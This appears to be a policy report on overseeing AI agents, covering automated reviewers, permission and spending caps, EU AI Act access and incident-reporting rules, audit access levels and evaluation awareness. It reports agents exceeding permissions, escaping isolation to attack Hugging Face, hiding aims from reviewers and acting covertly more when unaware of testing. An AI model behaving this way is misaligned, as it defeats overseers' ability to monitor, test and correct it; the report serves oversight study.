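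Isolation limits what an agent can reach. In a container with no network connection, an agent can ruin the files there but can't email them to anyone. Anthropic calls this approach safe but laborious, because users must configure each new capability, and work that needs the network breaks the isolation. The boundary can also fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face.

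Permission caps limit what an agent may do with the systems it can reach. If its account on the branch server is read-only, it can't delete a branch no matter how it words the command. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. If Claude's account had been unable to grant administrative control, the choice would have been harmless even if auto mode had not blocked it.

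Developers can also forbid particular actions. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban commands that delete whole folders (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Anthropic has a category called "hard denies", which covers actions such as sending secrets to outsiders, and the reviewer isn't supposed to approve these even if the user asks. But a model still has to decide whether an action belongs in the category, so a hard deny is less certain than a cap on permissions.

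Spending caps limit the total damage. Suppose an agent malfunctions and attempts 100 improper payments of $200 in a day. A reviewer that misses 17% of them would let through $3,400. With a cap of $500 a day, the agent could make at most two of the payments, even if the reviewer missed every one. The cap would also block a legitimate purchase of $600, and it would not prevent the $400 from going to the wrong person. A company with 30,000 agents would also need a cap on their combined spending, because at $500 each they could spend $15 million a day without any agent exceeding its own cap.

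Automatic stops halt an agent when a count or measurement passes a threshold, such as three blocked actions in a row. They are useful because nobody has to understand the problem first. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can itself do harm, so developers should choose in advance where an agent can safely halt.

### The example of securities trading

Stock markets have used limits of this kind for years because trading programs send orders faster than anyone can read them. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to a market must check orders automatically before sending them. Their software must reject any order that would take a customer over a preset credit limit or the broker over a capital limit. For example, if a customer has used $950,000 of a $1 million limit, the software must reject an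 order for another $100,000. It must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size looks like a mistake.

No one has to approve each order, but people remain responsible for the controls. The broker chooses the limits and must regularly review whether they work, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lacked such limits. On 1 August 2012, an out-of-date program on one of its eight servers began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

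People had several chances to stop it. The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but staff didn't generally read such messages as they arrived. The tool for monitoring the firm's positions relied entirely on people watching it. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new program from the seven servers where it was working properly.

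Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that would block new orders. The positions grew to several billion dollars. At their average rate of growth, an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within seconds. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. A limit that exists only in a policy document, or on a screen that someone is supposed to watch, gives little protection at this speed.

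A stop worked better during the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading in them for five seconds because incoming orders could have pushed the price much lower. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. In their joint report, US regulators said the pause had allowed selling pressure to ease and buyers to return.

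Five seconds isn't long enough for anyone to work out what has gone wrong. The pause still helped because someone had decided beforehand what should trigger it. But it covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. A developer who stops one misbehaving agent has a similar problem if other agents are already acting on the work it passed to them.

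Trading-style controls suit things that software can count, such as payments, deletions or messages sent. A trading order consists mostly of numbers, so software can easily tell when one is a hundred times too large. But it can't tell from a command to delete branches that a colleague still needs one of them. Deciding whether the user wanted a particular deletion still takes judgement.

### Whether automated review is still human oversight

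Automated review is arguably a form of human oversight, since people still set the policy and handle the exceptions. Vorwerck describes several companies that work this way. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but switches to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's work. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action himself when working on live systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens."

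This arrangement also makes better use of people's attention, because someone who gets 3 difficult requests is more likely to think about them than someone who gets 720 mostly trivial ones. The arrangement fits what Baum and Laux call control in anticipation, since people set the rules beforehand. Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic about satisfied customers, so other users may be less careful.

In other arrangements, nobody judges the particular case. Another of the Nuro engineer's agents ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed changes for him to read in the morning. He was responsible for what it did overnight, but he could not have stopped it if he was asleep. Being responsible for the results also does not meet Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight as an assigned job.

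The claim that people set the policy is also weaker for ordinary users. Auto mode comes with more than twenty default block rules, and Anthropic says users can start without writing any of their own. Someone who installs Claude Code and never opens the settings relies on a policy that Anthropic wrote. Because auto mode is now the default, many users won't have decided to use it.

The agent and its reviewer may also share blind spots. Auto mode's reviewer normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 and checks the work of another Claude model, while OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent. If related models learned the same wrong idea of what counts as permission, the reviewer would approve the agent's unauthorized actions. The misses that Anthropic examined are consistent with this concern, because the reviewer read too much into the user's words, much as an overeager agent does.

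The misses don't prove that the two models share blind spots, since an unrelated model or a tired person might have made the same mistakes. The 52 cases were also real errors by Claude models, so the 17% miss rate already includes any shared blind spots that a person noticed. Errors that the agent, the reviewer and the user all overlooked are more worrying, and they would never have entered the dataset. Using a reviewer from another developer would probably help, though models trained on similar material may still share weaknesses.

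Neither reviewer offers much protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Auto-review, noting that such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend also monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI has since reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor.

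On balance, an automated reviewer can be part of human oversight, but only if someone regularly checks its decisions and changes the rules when they turn out to be wrong. Those checks have to include actions the reviewer allowed. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions contained a refusal, which its staff took as a sign that auto mode was working. Refusals may show that the reviewer is active, but they don't show which actions it should have blocked but allowed.

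## What the law requires and what regulators may inspect

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. This category covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, and AI used for certain purposes in eight areas. These areas include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, as Duball notes in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

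Scoring people's creditworthiness is on the list, so a bank in the EU that used the loan system from the earlier example would have to follow the oversight rules. A coding agent would not normally count as high-risk, even if it can delete branches, because software development is not on the list. Most of the approval prompts described so far therefore exist because developers chose to include them.

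The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a delay, largely because the official guidance and technical standards weren't ready. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but it published only a draft, in May.

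### Duties to build oversight in

Article 14 of the Act first requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The official text (European Commission, *Article 14*) lists five things the design must enable an overseer to do.

The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it behaves strangely. For example, a loan officer would need to know that the model was trained on few applicants with foreign credit records and might score them inaccurately.

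The Act also explicitly requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially with systems that recommend decisions for people to take, as the bank's does.

The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 604 means little unless the officer knows its scale and what lowered it.

The overseer must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output, or to not use the system at all. This rules out a screen that only lets the overseer click "confirm".

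Finally, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state, since an abrupt stop can do harm.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14 doesn't specify whether the human must be in the loop or on the loop. A bank could probably comply with either, as long as the officer can actually reverse a refusal.

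The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. If the second person sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the figure stays close to 20%, so the benefit of a second check depends mostly on the two people working separately.

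The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of this technology, and their mistakes can lead to someone's arrest.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is close to Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight as an assigned role. The authority requirement is especially useful because it rules out a junior officer who knows that a refusal is wrong but needs a manager's permission to reverse it.

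Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each match. Other high-risk systems have no such requirement, so a bank could arguably comply with a log that shows every score and letter but not which officer confirmed a refusal or how long the officer took. Six months is also a short time for finding discrimination, as Earnest's long use of its models before its settlement suggests.

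### What "effective" leaves open

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't define the word. It sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch, no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one person may handle. Even if a developer supplied a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, the officer could still confirm 600 refusals an hour.

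The law requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what they do. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning didn't make professionals overrule the biased AI more often than the fair one.

Leaving the word undefined avoids setting a single catch rate for every system. The Act covers systems as different as exam grading and medical devices, and a rate that would be excellent for one could be unacceptable for another. A developer could also meet a fixed target by testing its overseers on errors that are easy to spot. Neither problem is a reason to exempt a company from measuring how its own overseers perform and showing the result to the regulator.

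Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes a little further in its guide to Article 14. It recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces errors to test whether its users rely on it too much. The planted command in Anthropic's experiment worked in much the same way. AESIA also recommends training that ends with an assessment, and a governance structure that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors.

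One of AESIA's examples is a system that grants aid to families at risk of social exclusion. The officials in charge should be able to see how often its predictions came true and whether it treats similar families alike. This would show overseers some of the totals they cannot see in a single case file.

The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to revise it once the Omnibus had passed. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when the guide came out. The standard could matter more than the guide, because companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Many companies will do no more than the standard requires, even if it requires only documents and buttons.

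### Access to high-risk systems

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of products such as toys and machinery, will enforce most of the high-risk rules. For a bank's loan system, the authority will normally be the national financial supervisor. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires developers to give these authorities full access to a system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data sets, as far as the authorities need them for their work. The access can be remote.

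In the loan example, the supervisor could use this to find that the training data included the default rates of applicants' colleges. It could then check whether the score disadvantaged some ethnic groups.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons for its request, and it can have the code only if it needs it to judge whether the system complies with the high-risk requirements and has exhausted its other tests and checks or found them insufficient. This protects trade secrets, but it also means that an authority may spend months on documents before it sees any code. The code may then explain little, because a machine-learning model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights (the numbers set during training), which Article 74 does not mention.

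An authority judging human oversight would also want to see logs. Article 21 of the *EU AI Act* requires developers to hand over a system's automatic logs on request, but only those under their control. The bank is more likely to have the record of what the loan officers did. Deployers such as the bank have a separate duty to cooperate with authorities, but they may not have kept that record.

The authority may also find that the bank's system runs on another company's general-purpose model, which the bank's supplier knows little about. It can then turn to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The European Commission's *Article 75* requires the AI Office to respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant.

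Since July 2026, the AI Office has also been the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This appears to include products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. For these systems it has powers that resemble those of a competition authority raiding a suspected cartel. Under the new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, its officials may:

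- enter the company's business premises in the EU
- examine and copy records, on whatever medium the company stores them
- question staff and record their answers
- seal rooms and files during the inspection
- order the company to explain its system and give access to it
- order the company to keep data that it might otherwise delete

If the company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the inspectors, using the police if necessary. If national law requires a court's permission to enter, the AI Office must obtain it. The court may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is needed.

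Officials can use these powers only on premises in the EU, so they could enter an American developer's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco, where most of the relevant staff probably work. They can also use them only to enforce duties that the Act imposes on the system they are inspecting, so they can't fault a coding agent's approval prompts under Article 14 unless the agent is high-risk.

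### Access to general-purpose models

Separate rules for the models themselves have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Companies that develop the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission can check on these companies using three powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as steps of increasing severity.

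Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can start by demanding the documentation that developers must keep and any other information needed to judge whether they comply. The request must state its purpose and a deadline.

The AI Office can then test the model, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows testing on two grounds: the information already obtained is insufficient to judge compliance, or the AI Office is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. The second ground applies in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts.

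As a last step, under RGPD's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

A developer that ignores any of these demands risks a fine. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that refuse information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to them as well.

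Article 92 mentions only access through APIs (the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model), "further appropriate technical means" and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, settles much of what "further appropriate technical means" covers, which a developer could otherwise have disputed for years. The Commission may also request the model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. Its access may extend to every level that the developer's own employees have.

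The employee standard is a clever choice because it adapts to the company. If engineers at a developer can run a version of the model without its safety filters, the Commission can ask to do the same, even if no one drafting the regulation knew such a version existed. Access alone does not determine how much the Commission can learn, since it could read a model's weights without understanding them.

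The regulation also prohibits developers from imposing technical constraints that materially impede a test, and it allows the Commission to specify a minimum speed. If a test needs 100,000 exchanges with the model and the developer allows only 100 an hour, the test would take almost six weeks of continuous running, and the developer might release a newer model before it finished.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to protect the tests' integrity and confidentiality. If the developer could read the test questions, it could train the model to answer them well without making the model safer in general. But without these logs, the developer would find it harder to tell whether someone had misused the Commission's access. That is a serious concern if the access includes the model's weights, because a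 person who copies them can run the model anywhere.

Outside experts can carry out the tests. The Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one during at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify them. This seems right, because few people can test the most advanced models and many of those people have worked with the developers. METR, for instance, investigated the Hugging Face incident from inside OpenAI. A complete ban on recent ties could leave the Commission with independent experts who have no direct experience with these models.

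If the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, it may order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. In ordinary proceedings, the developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten, not counting time spent in court.

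Unlike Article 75a, the rules on models don't let officials enter a building. If a developer refuses to hand over its weights, the Commission can fine it or restrict its model in the EU, but it can't seize the weights. Companies that earn a lot of money in Europe may comply to avoid losing the market.

### What the Commission has used so far

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a model specialised in cybersecurity. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, but these had not led to an offer of access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

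The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The office sent one to developers of advanced models, asking about security, testing by outside evaluators and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

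The summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, soon became the main subject. In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their AI systems, as dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November it sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

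Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the second round by saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission the whole picture and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, stronger powers to demand documents will not fully solve the problem, because a company can't hand over a record of something it never noticed.

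In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. On that account, the Commission had used the first of its three powers, to request information about the incidents, but had not yet demanded access to test a model.

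A formal case would be legally difficult because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests inside the companies. Bloomberg's sources described the opposing argument, that the companies may have failed to assess risks during internal research. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory but is much harder to defend when agents break into another company's servers. A court may still decide that the exemption's wording covers both.

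The AI Office may also lack the people to use its stronger powers. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small and that there were even fewer qualified outside evaluators. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts has begun to meet, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

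Reading what a company hands over also costs money, and an authority without a computing budget like that of the Hugging Face investigators could not get through the same records. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other organisations ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

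Employees can fill part of the gap. The AI Office has opened a channel through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Members of the public have a separate complaints form, but they must identify themselves and can't use it for complaints about a developer's duties concerning general-purpose models. The employees' channel is likely to be more useful for incidents inside a company, since outsiders rarely know about them.

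### Reporting laws in the United States and British practice

American states have relied more on requiring disclosure from developers than on giving officials access. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties and must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

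Developers covered by SB 53 must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law as signed does not authorize state officials to enter a developer's premises or test its models.

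The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might therefore be exempt from reporting, and so from the short deadline, unless the deception clause applied.

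New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the act depends mainly on what developers write down and report, although a dedicated office should be better able to notice when a report doesn't make sense.

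State attorneys general can also investigate under older laws that are not specific to AI. Massachusetts, for example, used its powers over unfair and discriminatory lending against Earnest. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that several US states were already looking into the summer's incidents too.

The United Kingdom has no comparable law on advanced models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them by agreement with the developers. In May 2026 it was the only public authority in Europe known to have tested Mythos directly, while the European Commission was still holding meetings. The British arrangement has so far produced more direct testing than the EU's legal powers have. But a developer can end a voluntary arrangement if it becomes inconvenient, as is likely when test results are bad.

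### Why reporting time matters

The main deadlines differ widely in length and in what starts the clock.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days after the developer becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, most advanced models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
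| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |

The code of practice in the table is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines in days.

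A case involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows what these differences mean in practice. The access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

None of the rules in the table applies to reports to the Australian government, but they can serve as a comparison. The government found out between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on when in August OpenAI became aware. Whatever the date, a deadline of 72 hours or five days from when OpenAI became aware would have expired before the government found out. A 15-day deadline would have done so only if OpenAI had known before 26 August.

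With a shorter deadline, the government would therefore have learned of the incident up to about five weeks earlier. A government can use that time to close the route the intruder used, look for similar access elsewhere and decide whether to warn the people affected. It can't do any of this until it knows about the incident, even if the company is investigating diligently.

Very short deadlines also cause problems. After three days a company may not know what its agents did, and an early report may be wrong or too vague to act on. The usual remedy is to require a brief first notice and a fuller report later. The event that starts the clock may need more attention. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer "determines" that an incident occurred, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time.

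But the longest delay in the Medicare case came before any of these reporting deadlines would have started to run. OpenAI became aware of the access at least 44 days after it happened. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI's first alert. Only monitoring can shorten the time before a developer becomes aware of an incident, so the AI Office's August questions about how developers monitor their models after release may prove as important as its later questions about particular incidents.

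## What different depths of access let an outsider verify

A regulator or an independent evaluator can check only the claims that its access allows. Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent won't delete branches on a shared server unless the user has clearly asked it to. An outsider could examine that claim at six depths of access, from the developer's published material to its internal records and staff.

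### From published documents to internal records

Published documents let an outsider verify what the developer has promised and whether it has contradicted itself. For example, anyone can notice if a developer's safety policy requires an outside test before each release but its report on a new model mentions none. But an outsider can't tell from these documents whether the developer ran its tests as described. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, points out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Publication creates little security risk, but readers may mistake the developer's claims for evidence.

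Confidential documents, such as full test reports, let an outsider verify whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. A reviewer might find that every branch test used a clearly worded request and none used a vague one like "clean up old branches". But *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, acknowledges that documents show how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it actually works. A leaked report can also show attackers which safeguards are weak.

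In black-box testing, the outsider sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. Evaluators sometimes also see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the agent deletes a shared branch without permission, the test proves that it can happen. If it deletes none in 100 tests, the outsider can't conclude that it never will. An agent that makes this mistake once in 1,000 attempts would pass all 100 tests about 90% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. Even this depth carries some risk, because people can use a model's outputs to train a competing one, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

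Testing without safeguards shows whether a model can't do something or merely refuses to. A developer can switch off the filters around the model or supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests. In the branch example, an outsider could turn off the automated reviewer and count how often the agent tries to delete shared branches. If it tries often, users depend heavily on the reviewer. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) to bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal. These tests measure worst-case behavior, so they can't verify how often the released product does harm. They also give evaluators a more dangerous model, which a malicious evaluator could use to prepare a cyberattack.

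With white-box access, evaluators can inspect the model's internals, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input). They might verify that the agent's activations differ between test projects and real ones, which would cast doubt on a perfect test score. *AI Integrity* (2026) says white-box methods can often find backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger) that black-box tests miss. But no current method can verify that a model has no hidden aim, because researchers can interpret only some of what the activations represent. The main risk of white-box access is theft of the weights.

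An outsider with access to training records, internal logs, monitoring systems and staff can verify what happens in practice. Logs could show how many shared branches the agent deleted for real users last month, and interviews could show whether anyone read the alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working on site could see how staff make and escalate decisions, and where this departs from written policy. Even with this access, an outsider can't verify that nothing happened outside the records. This depth of access also creates the greatest risk to users' privacy, because logs may contain their conversations and code.

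### What counts as "appropriate" access

The EU code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but specifies only that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make this concrete. They distinguish between access to the model, information about the model, and time, then combine these into three access levels (AL1 to AL3).

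| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Outputs, chain of thought, versions without safeguards | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities behind outputs | Also activations and full access to safety filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, description of safeguards | Also test methods and detailed settings | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
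| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

Evaluators at AL2, unlike those at AL1, can fine-tune the model and read the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer, an evaluator who sees the probabilities can learn this from a single query instead of repeating the query until the answer appears. At AL3, evaluators can also inspect and change what happens inside the model, and read the developer's full test reports.

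Developers have often given evaluators less time than AL1 requires. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest continuous pre-release access OpenAI reported giving was two to three weeks (at most 15 business days), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

Separating the three kinds of access makes it easier to see what an evaluator lacked. For example, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had detailed records of the agents' work, but Goyal and colleagues note that they couldn't query the main model involved.

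Evaluators can use the levels to report their access clearly, but AL1 is a weak minimum. The code defines best practice partly by what developers accept, so companies that give little access help keep the standard low. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others may read the code differently, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

Writers use "grey-box" to mean different things. Charnock and colleagues use it for AL2, a partial view inside the model. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, instructions and records of an agent's actions, but not the model's internals. A bank that uses another company's model would have this kind of access, while a regulator called in after an incident typically starts with black-box access. The bank's records would be more useful than the model's weights for judging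 how loan officers review cases, even though the weights are harder to obtain.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

Deep access to one model may still give a misleading picture of the company. An evaluator could spend a month inspecting a released model and learn nothing about a riskier one that staff use internally. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part that doesn't represent it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so an audit limited to OpenAI's released products would probably have missed the danger. An audit can also go out of date when the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

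Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What it can't rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, plus the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
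| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Direct evidence from one or more systems, internal records and interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and continuous monitoring of the company | Deception that compromises the monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

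An audit moves up a level mainly when auditors take less on trust. At AAL-1, auditors of the coding agent might report that it deleted no branches without permission in three weeks of tests. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the developer's tests, check that the model they tested is the one customers use, and confirm that staff followed the release procedure.

AAL-3 requires auditors to have authority to examine any system or decision, to track the company's computing power closely enough to notice an undisclosed major training run, and to be paid by someone other than the company. At AAL-4, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independent teams check one another's work and inspect the hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms-control treaty.

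They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Several of them work for evaluators that could gain business from audits. The scale would still help the public tell whether outsiders checked a company's statements or mostly relied on them, since "independently audited" could mean either.

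### When a model recognises a test

A black-box test is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this assumption is becoming less safe because recent models can often recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

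Some models write in their chain of thought that they seem to be in a test, so an evaluator who can read it can count these cases. To find out whether such thoughts affect behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the 13.2% would have underestimated by almost half how often the model acts covertly when it isn't aware of being tested. Standard black-box access doesn't let evaluators edit a model's reasoning, so most outsiders couldn't have run this experiment.

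Reading the chain of thought also misses cases where a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outsiders with only black-box access could not have discovered or checked these findings.

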